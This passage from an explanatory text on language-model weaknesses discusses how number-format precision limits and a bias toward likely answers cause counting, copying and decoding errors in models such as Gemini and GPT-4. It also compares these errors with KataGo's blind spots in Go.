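As a great simplification, suppose the last position averages all the digits. With nine ones and a zero, the average is 0.9. With 300 ones and a zero it is 0.99668, and with 301 ones and a zero it is 0.99669. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format whose values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both averages are stored as the same number. With 600 ones and a zero, the average rounds to exactly 1, the same as if there were no zero.

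Barbero and colleagues prove a related result for transformers, assuming that information about position fades with distance. If two texts differ only in that one repeats the last token once more, the numbers the model uses for prediction become more alike as the texts get longer. Once the difference is too small for the number format to store, the model must respond to both texts in the same way. In Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model, the difference was close to that limit at about 50 digits when the digits were all ones. Varied digits delayed the problem.

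They also explain why the last digit is harder to copy than the first. Information from an early token can reach the last position through all the positions in between, while information from the last token can pass only through its own position in each layer. This part of the analysis is rougher because it treats the averaging weights as independent of the text.

Gemini was also poor at counting. The researchers asked it to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a row, count the ones among zeros, and count how often a word appeared in a sentence. They prompted it for the answer alone, for step-by-step work, and for step-by-step work with examples. Accuracy fell quickly as the rows got longer. By far the most common answer was 100, which suggests that Gemini was estimating instead of counting.

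The loss of information can explain why Gemini confuses two long rows, but not why it so often settles on 100. McCoy and colleagues' results help explain that. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one example, but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that is much less common in written text. Across every length from 1 to 100, GPT-4's accuracy at counting characters correlated more strongly with how common the right number was (a rank correlation of 0.88) than with how large it was (0.76). It was also much more accurate for common numbers than for less common numbers one or two away.

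Both causes probably contribute, with the network losing the exact count and giving a familiar number instead. However, Barbero and colleagues measured the loss of information in Gemma and the wrong answers mostly in Gemini, so they have not shown that the loss caused the errors.

Training on more counting examples cannot restore information that the number format has dropped. Among language-model errors, this one best supports the view that the network's design causes the failure. Barbero and colleagues propose changing the input or the method instead of adding examples. In Gemma, putting a comma after every third digit kept the stored numbers clearly apart. The researchers also expect tools to help, since a short program can count a row of any length.

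### Answers that are too unlikely

Some tasks have a fixed rule, so how common the answer is should not affect accuracy. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would affect language models' accuracy, because the models are trained mainly to predict likely text. To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, used a program to replace some of the words to make less likely versions, then shuffled the words in those versions to make very unlikely ones. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy when the right answer was an ordinary sentence and when it was a shuffled one. The acronym task used common and rare words instead.

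| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin, a word game that moves letters around | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Form a word from the first letters of other words | 76% | 67% |

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

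P(answer given input) is proportional to P(input given answer) × P(answer)

If a model could apply the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer, and how common the right answer was would not matter. When a model is slightly uncertain about the cipher, the first factor is above zero for several answers, and the second factor favours the most common of them.

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode the sentence "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" and wrote "own" instead of "owl". As a made-up example, suppose the coded letters fitted "owl" nine times as well as "own", but "own" was a thousand times as likely at the end of that sentence. The model would then favour "own" by about 111 to 1, even though it had read the letters fairly well. Across many real test sentences with one odd word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both wrote the more likely sentence more often than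 the correct one. This tendency is often useful because it corrects typing errors.

People would probably also find a shuffled sentence harder to decode if they tried to read it as they went, but someone who applied the rule letter by letter would do equally well on shuffled and unshuffled sentences. The sentences with one odd word are a fairer test because they are still grammatical.

The models were also worse at rare versions of a task. GPT-4 got 33% of answers right when multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and none when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly in alphabetical order and 32% in reverse order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often on the web. For numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% and 80% of the lists correctly, respectively. These differences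 seem to come from how often each version appears in the training data, so more examples of the rare versions should help. The preference for likely answers is harder to remove with data, since models learn it directly from pretraining.

McCoy and colleagues used simple prompts and did not claim that the tasks were beyond the models. They note that asking for step-by-step reasoning can raise accuracy substantially. OpenAI trained o1 specifically to reason, which made it an important test. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), by the same researchers, found that o1 did substantially better than earlier models on many of the tasks, but that its results still followed the same patterns. The researchers suggest that o1 probably still learned partly by predicting the next word. Better reasoning should make the effect smaller, since a model that is nearly certain of the rule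 has less need to guess.

### Shortcuts in text and in Go

The preference for likely answers resembles KataGo's suspected shortcut for counting liberties, which works for nearly every group except large rings. In ordinary text, the more likely reading is nearly always right, so training rarely penalizes a model for relying on it. The inputs that cause errors can be described in a sentence, and finding them does not take a search like those for universal triggers, because any task with an unlikely right answer may cause an error.

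GPT-4's errors are less clearly a blind spot than KataGo's. It decoded only 51% of the ordinary sentences in rot-13, so many of its mistakes there come from general weakness. Its drop in accuracy from 97% to 53% on reversed sentences is a better example, but it is still less complete than the failure of KataGo without search, which lost every game to the ring attack. The failures on reversed facts and under-trained tokens were more consistent, but they come from things the model never learned, rather than from a shortcut that usually works.

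Language models have one remedy that KataGo lacks. Wu had to write a ladder reader by hand and build it into KataGo, whereas a language model with access to a computer can write its own program to count items or decode a cipher, and the program works equally well for likely and unlikely answers. This is an advantage of broad pretraining, since the model learns to write such programs from the same varied data that leads to the error. But the model has to recognise that it needs the program and give it the right input. Barbero and colleagues point out that this often means copying part of the prompt into the tool, and Gemini could not reliably copy even the last digit of a long row.
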